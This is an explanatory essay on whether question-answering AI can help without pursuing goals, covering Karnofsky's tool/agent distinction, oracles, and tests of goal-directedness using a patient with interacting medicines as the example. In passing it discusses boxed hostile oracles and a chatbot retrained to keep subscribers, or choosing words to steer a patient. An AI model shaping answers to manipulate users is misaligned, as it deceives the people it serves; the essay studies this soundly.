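# Question-answering AI without goals, and the difference between tools and agents

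## What are question-answering systems, tools and agents?

A question-answering system is a computer program whose only output is answers to questions. Pocket calculators and library search boxes are simple examples. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs based on the effects it predicts they will have. For example, a self-driving car brakes because it predicts that braking will keep it from hitting the van ahead. Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long asked whether systems that only answer questions could provide most of the benefit while leaving all decisions and actions to people.

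One difficulty is that a correct answer can be a poor one. Suppose a patient asks a question-answering system what time of day to take a medicine, not knowing that it interacts dangerously with another medicine they take. The answer "In the evening, with food" may be true, but it leaves the patient in danger. A test that marked the system only on the truth of its answers would still give it full marks. A pharmacist would mention the interaction. Could a system do the same without trying to change the world or the patient?

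Public AI systems in late 2026 both answer questions and take actions. ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), answers questions and also runs assistants called dots. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can detect that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a health product that combines clinical answers with agents that operate healthcare software.

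### Basic terms

An objective is the quantity that training or search pushes a system to increase. For a spam filter, it might be the share of messages sorted correctly. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the filter's internal numbers in whatever direction raises that share. A route planner applies its objective through search, by comparing candidate routes and keeping the quickest. Having an objective in this sense is very different from wanting something. The finished spam filter, for example, may contain nothing that represents the share of messages sorted correctly.

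A world model is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what leads to what. A weather program's world model consists of today's pressures and temperatures and the physics used to forecast tomorrow's. A user model represents what a user believes, wants and plans to do. Language-learning apps keep a rough one when they track which words a learner knows and which the learner keeps getting wrong. The two models can disagree. Suppose a shop closes at 5:00 according to the world model, but the user model shows that the user believes it closes at 6:00 and plans to arrive at 5:30. The closing time is then an information gap, meaning a fact that the system has, that the user lacks and that is relevant to the user's decision. The drug interaction the patient doesn't know about is also an information gap if the system has that fact.

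A narrow AI system does one kind of task, while a general one does many. A chess program is narrow, however well it plays, and an assistant that drafts letters, explains tax rules and debugs code is far more general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can handle nearly any intellectual task a person can. Most of the older arguments about question-answering systems concern AGI.

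"Agent" is the most contested of these terms. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along four properties: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect one's surroundings), goal complexity and generality. It profiles the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT 3.5 as a plain chatbot and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with access to software tools. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a more permissive test, under which a system is agentic if it either directs its own work towards a goal, by splitting the goal into parts, revising its plan and deciding when to stop, or has access to an environment such as files or the web. A program that consults three web pages before answering would therefore qualify, although its user receives only an answer. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even a question-answering language model is an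 agent once it interacts with a persistent world, because the text it produces is a kind of action.

These definitions pick out real differences, but they make it easy to overlook the one that matters for the patient, which is whether a system's expectations about effects explain its choice of output. On the definition at the start of this section, this is what makes a system an agent. Having effects is not enough, since every answer has them. A smoke detector's beep may empty a building, but the detector beeps because smoke has reached its sensor. No part of it forecasts the evacuation or selects the beep for that reason, though the engineer who designed it did both.

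### Karnofsky's tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known statement of the distinction in 2012. It was part of a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which researched the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage.

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. The program compares many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings and look again, or ignore it. One could describe the program's behaviour after the fact as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but one could do that for any behaviour, and no such function determines what the software does. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps therefore has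 no reason to trick anybody.

The general version compares two programs, each with two steps:

- A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. It then shows the user that action, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that score well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

A tool and an agent use the same calculation. If programmers can separate it from the step that carries out the result, they can make the program display the result rather than act on it. Karnofsky thought this separation was nearly always possible. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

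*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an exchange with the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, describes an earlier form of the idea as a two-line program. The first line feeds data and a hypothetical action into a prediction function, and the second prints the prediction. This program only predicts what would follow from an action that somebody else proposes, whereas the 2012 tool searches through actions for the best one. The exchange already mentions Google Maps, which searches as the 2012 tool does.

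Tallinn worried that anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to such a system and turn the pair into an agent. The program might repeatedly ask the system which packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but for a different reason. It would help its user get whatever they wanted, so on this view the main danger comes from the user.

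Karnofsky used the distinction between tools and agents to challenge the Singularity Institute's view of AGI. The institute held that an AGI would probably be catastrophic unless its builders first worked out how to give it the right goals, a property it called "Friendliness". Karnofsky objected that this assumed an AGI would have goals. He argued that a tool-AGI could be extraordinarily useful and much safer. People could inspect its reasoning without fear that it was misleading them on purpose, and could even use it to work on Friendliness. Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, he thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default too.

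Karnofsky anticipated several replies. One was that an AGI would have to come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would end in an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. A second reply was that good calculation needs fresh data, and that gathering data is itself a form of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can print a proposal for collecting more where that would help. He conceded more to the third reply, that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. But he argued that if that is the danger, the remedy is security against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to wait for a theory of Friendliness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had already objected to an earlier version of the proposal, arguing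 that a system needs goals even to decide how to think.

The appeal to existing software has held up less well than the rest of the argument. Programmers wrote the routing code in Google Maps and could see where the calculation ended and the display began. Training a large language model produces a large set of numbers, with no line of code that separates the two. Karnofsky acknowledged that some paths to AGI might rule out a tool mode, and gave the "black box" emulation of a human mind as an example. One can still put a language model behind a screen that only displays text, but this determines what happens to the output, not how the model arrived at it.

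Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI risk, though on a narrower point than people sometimes suppose. In 2012 he had wondered why so few experts seemed worried, and the tool-agent distinction seemed a likely reason. By the time he wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he had concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was weak evidence of safety. This removes one reason to think the distinction is important, but it does not show that tools are impossible.

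### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

"Oracle" is the older word for a very capable question-answering system. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition restricts the system's outputs but not its internal workings.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other types of AI, genies and sovereigns, in a chapter that Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. If asked about a repeat prescription, an oracle would report which pharmacy has the medicine in stock. A genie would order the medicine on request and then stop. A sovereign might manage the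 patient's prescriptions for years, reordering and substituting medicines without further instructions.

Under this scheme, a pocket calculator is already a superintelligent oracle, though a very narrow one. An oracle in Bostrom's sense can be either a tool without goals or a rational agent whose builders let it act only through its answers. Bostrom also thought that each type of system in the scheme could more or less do the work of the others. For example, an oracle could act in the world through a person who followed its every instruction. The types therefore differ less in what they could ultimately achieve than in how people would try to keep control of them.

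Grace points out that whether a system has goals is separate from whether humans oversee it. She imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books, without anyone supervising each step and without aiming at any particular result. Such a program is autonomous, but it is hardly an agent in the sense that worries people.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from two kinds of oracle that the Singularity Institute discussed. One was a hostile agent locked in a box, whose keepers hoped to force answers out of it. The other was a machine with a utility function carefully designed to make it "wish" to answer helpfully, which he thought would probably be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. His tool was supposed to have no wishes, hostile or helpful. Because "oracle" can refer to such different machines, it is worth asking which one somebody means when they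 propose building one.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, draws the same distinction in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012). He separates "True Oracle AIs", which seek goals such as answering every question, from "Oracular non-AIs", which are more like very good calculators. He divides the second group into three designs. An advisor takes in data about the world and works out what we ought to do. A question-answerer takes in data and a question and computes the answer. A predictor takes in data and returns probabilities for future data.

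An advisor would tell the patient to hold off and call the pharmacist. A strictly literal question-answerer would reply "in the evening". A predictor would give the chance of a dangerous reaction if the patient takes both medicines tonight.

Muehlhauser was pessimistic about advisors, question-answerers and predictors alike. An advisor needs a complete account of human values before it can say what anyone ought to do, so it is as hard to build safely as a Friendly AI. A question-answerer has the same problem as soon as someone asks it what they ought to do. A predictor's predictions can influence the events they are about.

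The objection to advisors looks too strong for everyday cases. An advisor can state that two medicines interact without a full theory of human values, and the patient can decide how much the risk matters. But the predictor's reply also has a gap, since somebody first had to ask about both medicines together. A system could make thousands of true predictions about this patient's evening, and something has to select the one about the interaction. Karnofsky's tool does not obviously help. It displays likely intermediate outcomes as well as the best action, so it might well show a dangerous reaction. But the patient asked about the time of day, and the reaction would appear only if the tool's calculation also covered the second medicine.

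### Two claims about useful help

The pharmacist's behaviour can be described in two ways. In the first, the pharmacist knows something the patient does not, sees that it bears on what the patient is about to do, and says it. In the second, the pharmacist is trying to keep the patient safe and picks whatever words will achieve that, by stressing the danger, repeating it, or perhaps frightening the patient a little. The second description fits an agent. Sceptics about question-answering systems doubt that the first could ever be enough, and they base their doubts on two claims.

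One argument is that useful help requires persuasion. If a patient hears that two medicines interact but takes both anyway, the information has done no good. A helpful system would then have to choose its words for their effect on what the patient believes or does.

The other claim is that giving useful help requires pursuing goals. The system must choose which facts are worth mentioning, and in harder cases it must plan an inquiry before it can report anything. Perhaps no system could do this well without aiming at some result, whether the patient's health or just a good answer.

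Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A system might pursue accurate answers single-mindedly and never try to persuade anyone. Another might produce persuasive text because it learned to imitate persuasive people, without any aim of its own that the persuasion serves.

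## How can one tell whether a system pursues goals?

The claim that useful help requires pursuing goals is hard to test without a way to tell which systems have goals. As Karnofsky noted about Google Maps, one can always find a utility function that fits a system's behaviour after the fact, so finding one doesn't show that the system has goals. For example, a function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else will always fit. Even a brick maximises such a function by staying where someone left it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude functions constructed like this. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways, which give conflicting results for some ordinary systems.

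### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

One approach is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. On Dennett's view, this is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. It adds nothing to one's understanding of a brick, but it is useful for a chess program. Few people could predict the program's next move by tracing its code, whereas a decent player can often do so by assuming that it is trying to win.

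How useful it is to treat a system as if it had goals depends partly on what else the observer knows. Someone who has never seen a thermostat might find it helpful to suppose that it wants the room at 20°C, while an engineer with the wiring diagram has no need to. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts that only the human operator of a calculator or compiler has a goal, but finds this stance increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator may ask what it was trying to do.

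Levine also points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, or may like it and believe the place is closed.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on cause and effect. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines the system's action from the information it has.

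In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Heading right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30% of the time. The experimenters could then reverse the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts heading left, then getting the cheese was a reason for its choice. If the mouse had no way to learn about the change, we could infer nothing about its reasons from its failure to adapt.

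Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If someone widens the pipe, the rock does not adjust. The test also excludes made-to-order utility functions, because a function fitted to what a system did gives no reason to expect the system to adapt when the effects of its actions change.

A thermostat also fails the test. Levine points out that if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder, because it switches the machine on whenever the temperature drops. But Kenton and colleagues note that designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, they count the training process as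 an agent but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the decisions to study and a candidate utility function U.
2. For each level of success at U that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.)
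3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

In symbols:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E [ Σ ( log m(D | I) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and m is any of the policies from the second step. D is a decision, I is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

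Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction from the second step gives that choice an 80% chance, and its average log probability is −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each side would average −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

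A system always scores zero for a goal that its decisions cannot affect, and it scores lower for easy goals. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world with a cliff, the best policy's score fell because more policies could do well by luck. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

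The MEG score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can include. If it can include the system's own actions, one can again tailor a function to the system's behavior, and every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it produces would therefore not be very informative. One would have to measure it against later effects, such as what users believe or do after reading the text. But calculating MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which for a chatbot consists largely of people.

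### Measurements on language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, though by simpler methods than MEG. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model that cannot do a task from one that can but does not use its full ability. Their score is:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

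A score of 1 means the model uses its full ability, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a command that gave noisy measurements of each block's height. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how well it would choose blocks for the tower if it measured them just as carefully.

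Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

These models date from early 2025 or before. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could still be pursuing another goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which could conflict with careful measuring.

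In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

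This comes close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. When the key's effect changed, the model's behaviour mostly changed with it. A language model can adapt in this way while its weights stay the same, because it can read about the change in its prompt. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the model may have been applying one fixed rule to two visibly different mazes.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps had around 70% of squares correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to these maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like reasonable moves by a system with a faulty picture of the maze, rather than moves made without a goal. This partly helps with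 the problem Levine describes, because it gives evidence about a system's beliefs that does not come from its behaviour. But changing the internal activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the experiment does not show that the map guides them.

Both groups gave a model a goal and let it act. Their results show that language models can pursue a goal given in a prompt, though somewhat unevenly. This leaves open whether a chatbot that answers a patient's medical question has any aim concerning that patient.

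### Dividing agency into parts

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a highly intelligent system without goals, which it calls the Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, explain the plan by dividing agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
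- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goals. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three makes a system much less risky. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect the world if it lacks affordances, and a system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them one way rather than another. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two.

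LawZero's idea of preference is broad. A program that sorts pairs of medicines into safe and dangerous has no preference in this sense if its training rewards it only for accurate probabilities, but it does have one if its developers count dangerous pairs double. Even then, it would fail the causal test, because it would give the same warnings however patients reacted to them. Many hospitals would probably want the double weighting, so a preference of this kind isn't always a reason for alarm.

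According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model that only predicts human text is not goal-directed either, but developers can easily make it goal-directed with instruction training, reinforcement learning or a scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the theory, adds that a goal requires a persistent state, because the system must keep track of which goal it is pursuing. In the maze experiments, the prompt could serve as that state.

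*Computing with Agentic Oracles* counts a system as agentic if it directs itself or has access to an environment. The paper is mainly about how much work such a system does to produce an answer, which the person asking can't see. It contrasts these systems with "stationary" oracles, which draw their answer to a given question from the same probability distribution every time. A stationary oracle can look things up if it follows a predetermined procedure, such as retrieving documents and then writing an answer. It becomes agentic if it decides for itself what to look up next and when to stop.

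Read-only access to an environment is enough to meet the definition, so the definition alone is a poor guide to danger. The paper treats changes to the environment as a separate risk. A wrong answer from a stationary oracle usually only means asking another question, whereas a system that can change files might take a step that makes the task impossible to finish.

### Four systems compared

The table applies each test to a thermostat, a route planner, a chatbot that answers from memory and a system that searches the web before it answers. Kenton and colleagues apply the causal test to the thermostat themselves. The other results in the table come from applying the definitions.

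| System | Intentional stance | Causal test | MEG | LawZero's pillars | Agentic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely useful | Fails, unless its designers count as part of it | High for room temperature | Low overall | Does not apply, as it answers no questions |
| Route planner | Useful for predicting the route shown | Depends which effect changes | High for travel time, if drivers follow it | Prefers quick routes; few affordances | No, if its procedure and data are fixed |
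| Chatbot answering from memory | Useful | Uncertain | Uninformative for its text; unknown for its users | Intelligent; few affordances; goals depend on training | Only if it directs its own work |
| System that searches the web | Useful | May pass for search results; uncertain for users | As for the chatbot | As for the chatbot, with more affordances | Yes, if it directs its own search |

The thermostat scores well on MEG but fails the causal test because MEG measures behaviour only under the conditions the system normally meets. With a working heater, a thermostat behaves exactly as a system with the goal of keeping the room at 20°C would, and the two behave differently only if somebody changes the wiring.

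Whether the route planner seems to pursue a goal depends on which effect one changes. If a bridge closes and the map data include the closure, the planner displays another route, so it seems to be an agent that aims at short journeys. But if drivers started doing the opposite of whatever the screen shows, the planner would still display the quickest route, because it responds to facts about roads and not to how its display affects drivers.

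For a question-answering system, the second kind of change is more revealing. Suppose the system learns that patients who read the word "dangerous" stop taking all their medicines. If it chooses words to keep the patient safe, it now has a reason to choose different ones, but if it only reports what it knows about the two medicines, its report will stay the same. A chatbot might do either, depending on its training and its prompt, so it is uncertain whether it pursues goals.

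The web-searching system might pursue a goal when it searches but not when it writes its answer. If its first search brings up only advertisements, it may keep changing the search terms until it finds a medical source. It would then pass the causal test with respect to its search results. It could still write its answer without regard to how the patient will react. If so, a system might need to pursue some goals to be useful, but none that concern the user.

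### Is an answer an action?

*From AGI to ASI* counts an oracle as an agent if its world persists from one question to the next, because its text is a kind of action. On this view, an oracle restricted to text controls less, and more slowly, but is still an agent. Text can have large effects because people act on what they read, and their actions change the world that the next question comes from.

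The best reply is that, as with the smoke detector, a system's effects show that it can influence the world but don't show whether it has goals. A system that cannot affect an outcome gets a MEG score of zero for that outcome, so influence is necessary for goal-directedness. It isn't sufficient, because a program that published random sentences to millions of readers might have enormous influence and would still score zero.

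The objection is still a useful warning, because an oracle whose answers have lasting effects could use them to pursue a goal if it ever acquired one. Developers could accidentally give it one by training it on the consequences of its earlier answers. LawZero proposes consequence-invariant training to prevent this.

### Where does the system end?

The answer for the thermostat depended on whether its designers counted as part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency always depends on choices like this. Nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries between itself and its environment, and the choice among them is arbitrary. The other properties that the paper associates with agency, such as being the source of one's own actions, also depend on arbitrary choices. If so, the question of whether a chatbot is an agent has no answer until someone chooses a frame of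 reference.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes instead to look at how a system processes information, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of processing. But the objection mostly points out an unwelcome consequence of frame-dependence, which doesn't show that the view is false.

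A better reply is that the verdict is relative but not arbitrary. Speed is also relative, since a train passenger can be still relative to the seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track, but both speeds are matters of fact. Similarly, the causal test has a definite answer once someone has specified the system, the effects and the changes to be made.

In practice, one should therefore test more than one boundary around the system. A company might retrain its chatbot every month on records of which replies kept customers subscribed. Between updates, the chatbot alone might fail the causal test for the goal of keeping subscribers. The chatbot and the retraining process together would pass it, because if different replies began to keep customers, next month's version would give those instead. A patient who asked this chatbot about two medicines would receive an answer that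 the larger system had shaped to keep them paying, even if nothing inside the chatbot represented that aim.

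## How could a system find out what a user does not know?

To warn the patient about the second medicine, a system has to single out the interaction from everything else it knows. The work divides into three steps:

1. Infer what the user is trying to do. A patient who asks what time of day to take a medicine probably plans to take it today, along with whatever else they usually take.
2. Compare what the user seems to believe with the world model. The patient seems to think the two medicines are safe together, while the world model has them interacting.
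3. Rank the information gaps. The patient may not know who makes the tablets either, but that matters much less tonight.

Programs from the 1970s handled simple versions of the first two steps. Decision theory gives an exact rule for the third, but the rule needs numbers that are hard to get.

### Inferring the plan behind a question

One early program played the clerk at a train station's information booth. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, explain how it deals with the question "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Taken literally, this asks for a yes or a no. The program reasons from the literal question to a plan:

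- The traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
- People who ask whether something is true often want it to be true, so the traveller probably wants the clerk to know the time.
- The clerk has to know the time in order to tell anyone, so the traveller probably wants to be told.
- Telling someone the time results in their knowing it, so that is probably what the traveller is after.

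The program then searches the plan for obstacles, which are goals the traveller cannot easily reach without help. Here the obstacle is not knowing the time, so the program answers "Yes, at 3:15."

Each of these inferences is only plausible. A parent dropping a child at the station might ask the child the same question and want only a yes. Someone who asks whether a train is late usually hopes that it isn't, so the program must also consider that a questioner may want the opposite of what they ask about. It therefore scores the competing interpretations. For example, it lowers the score of any interpretation in which people are trying to bring about something they believe is already true.

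The same method could find the patient's problem. The system would infer that the patient plans to take both medicines this evening, and would identify the interaction as an obstacle to doing so safely. But the plan would be harder to infer than at a station booth, where most people are catching or meeting a train, so there are few plans to consider. Someone who asks about a medicine might be taking it themselves, caring for a parent or writing a novel.

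Allen and Perrault define much of helpful behaviour as "the adoption by one agent of a goal of another", followed by an attempt to achieve it. Their program treats each possible reply as an action with effects, such as the traveller learning the time, so it is a very modest agent by the definition used so far. But finding the obstacle only requires the program to represent the traveller's goal, just as a chess commentator can point out a threat to White's queen without wanting White to win. The program therefore supports the claim that useful help requires pursuing goals less than it seems to.

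### Correcting a false assumption

The wording of a question can also reveal a mistaken belief. Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagines someone asking a university database which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The database finds none. The person then asks whether anyone failed (nobody did) and how many people passed (zero). Only a fourth question reveals that the university did not run the course that spring. The first three answers were correct but close to useless, which Kaplan calls "stonewalling".

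In Kaplan's explanation, a question presumes a statement if all of its possible direct answers, or all but one, imply that statement. If someone asks which students failed CIS500, every answer except "none" implies that the course ran. Someone who knew that the course had not run would already know that the answer was "none" and would have no reason to ask. A system can therefore infer from the question that the person believes the course ran.

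Kaplan's program, CO-OP, turns this into a mechanical check. It represents the query "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the whole query finds nothing, the program runs the query's nine connected parts separately, including "students that got Fs" and "linguistics courses". If the database contains no linguistics courses, the program reports that instead of answering "None".

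CO-OP needs no special knowledge of universities, because it uses only the database and the grammar of the question. It also doesn't predict how the person will react. If people started leaving angrily whenever a program corrected them, CO-OP would still correct them in the same words. It is a small counterexample to the claim that useful help always requires pursuing goals.

However, the method would not help the patient. CO-OP looks for a false assumption only when a query returns nothing, and the patient's question has an answer. The question also doesn't mention the second medicine, so no part of the query would lead to it.

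To handle this case, a system has to track the user's beliefs separately from its own. Earlier accounts of plan inference assumed that the two were the same, as *A Model Of Plan Inference* points out, and this prevents a system from responding properly to a plan that won't work. A system that knows about the interaction, and assumes the patient knows too, would conclude that no sensible patient plans to take both medicines tonight. It would then look for some other plan behind the question and miss the danger. *A Model Of Plan Inference* drops the assumption and traces a faulty plan to particular disagreements between the user's beliefs and the system's, which determine what a good answer should contain.

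### Answers that fit a decision

A station clerk who finds three obstacles still has to decide which to mention first and whether to mention the third at all. Linguists and psychologists have studied such choices with the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models in which speakers choose words by weighing how useful they are against how much effort they take. In *Why do you ask?*, Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues used the framework to model both the questioner and the answerer. Their models reproduce a classic finding that people give more or less information in reply to the same question, depending on why they think the questioner wants it.

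In simplified form, the account gives an answer r to a question q this value:

Value(r) = Σ P(D | q) × EU(r, D) − C(r)

D is a decision the questioner might be facing, and P(D | q) is how likely that decision is, given the question and the setting. EU(r, D) is how well the questioner can expect to do in D after hearing r. The sum runs over all the decisions that might be behind the question, and C(r) is the effort of giving and taking in the answer. In these models, speakers choose high-value answers more often than low-value ones, but not always.

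In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people choose extra information by its relevance to the questioner's goal. In one story, a customer asks "Do you have iced tea?" at a place that has none, but does have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. They compared a plain "no" with answers that also mention one of the other drinks, and with one that lists all three. They expected people to offer whatever would best serve the customer's purpose, probably the iced coffee, and to leave out the rest. They also varied the story before the question, since a different setting can suggest a different purpose. The results of their two studies suggest that people do choose extra information this way. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025) return to the same kind of yes-or-no question in *Relevant answers to polar questions*.

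This is roughly what the patient needs from a system. A medical chatbot shouldn't recite the leaflet, just as the barman doesn't recite the menu.

### What telling the patient is worth

As an example of such a calculation, suppose the patient values taking both medicines together at 10 if it is harmless, because it is convenient, and at −100 if the medicines interact badly. Taking them several hours apart is safe but slightly annoying, so the patient values it at 8.

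The patient thinks there is a 1% chance of an interaction. By that estimate, taking them together is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. This is more than 8, so the patient plans to take them together.

The system estimates that taking the medicines together has a 60% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of gaining 10, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56. If the system tells the patient about this risk and the patient separates the medicines, the result is worth 8, so telling the patient gains 8 − (−56) = 64.

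The general rule is:

Gain = EU(what the user would do if told) − EU(what the user would do otherwise) − reading cost

Both expected values use the system's probabilities. The user's probabilities matter only for predicting what the user will do. If the system is wrong about the medicines, most of the 64 is imaginary, and the patient has to set a second alarm unnecessarily.

Every fact also takes time and attention to read. Suppose taking the tablet with a full glass of water would make the patient better off by 0.5, but reading about it would make them worse off by 1. The system should then leave it out. Twenty such facts would leave the patient worse off by 10, and the patient might miss the warning among them.

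The warning can work even if the patient doesn't accept the system's figure of 60%, because separating the medicines becomes the better choice once the chance of an interaction exceeds 2/110, or about 1.8%. A patient who only half trusts the system would still separate them. The values can also be fairly rough. Even if the patient hated taking medicines twice a day and valued it at −20 rather than 8, that would still be far better than the −56 expected from taking them together.

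This is a value-of-information calculation in which the system already has the information and the user does not. In the more familiar version, a decision-maker has to judge how useful a fact would be before learning it, which matters when a system is deciding whether to ask the user something.

### Ranking without predicting what the user will do

A system can fill some gaps in a user's knowledge with simpler rules that don't require it to forecast what the user will do. A hospital might give its system a checklist of dangerous interactions and instruct it to mention any that involve medicines in the patient's record. Or the system could estimate the user's beliefs about a list of standard topics and mention any on which the user seems badly wrong.

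The table compares these rules in four cases with the same payoffs as before. Under the belief-gap rule, the system mentions a topic when the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. The value rule uses a reading cost of 1.

| Case | Checklist | Belief gap | Value to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient puts the chance at 0.01, system at 0.6 | Mention | Mention (gap 0.59) | Mention (gain 64 before cost) |
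| Patient at 0.01, system at 0.03 | Mention | Omit (gap 0.02) | Mention (gain 1.3 before cost) |
| Patient at 0.2, system at 0.9 | Mention | Mention (gap 0.7) | Omit (patient already separates them) |
| Patient at 0.01, system at 0.6, but the interaction is new and on nobody's list | Omit | Omit | Mention (gain 64 before cost) |

The checklist is the same for every patient, so it repeats warnings to people who already know them, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them. It also misses anything that its authors left out. Its great advantage is that anyone can inspect it, so a hospital can find out exactly why a warning did not appear.

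The belief-gap rule accounts for what the patient believes but not for what is at stake. In the second row, a difference of only two percentage points makes the patient's plan a mistake. In the third row, the patient badly underestimates the danger but is already doing the right thing.

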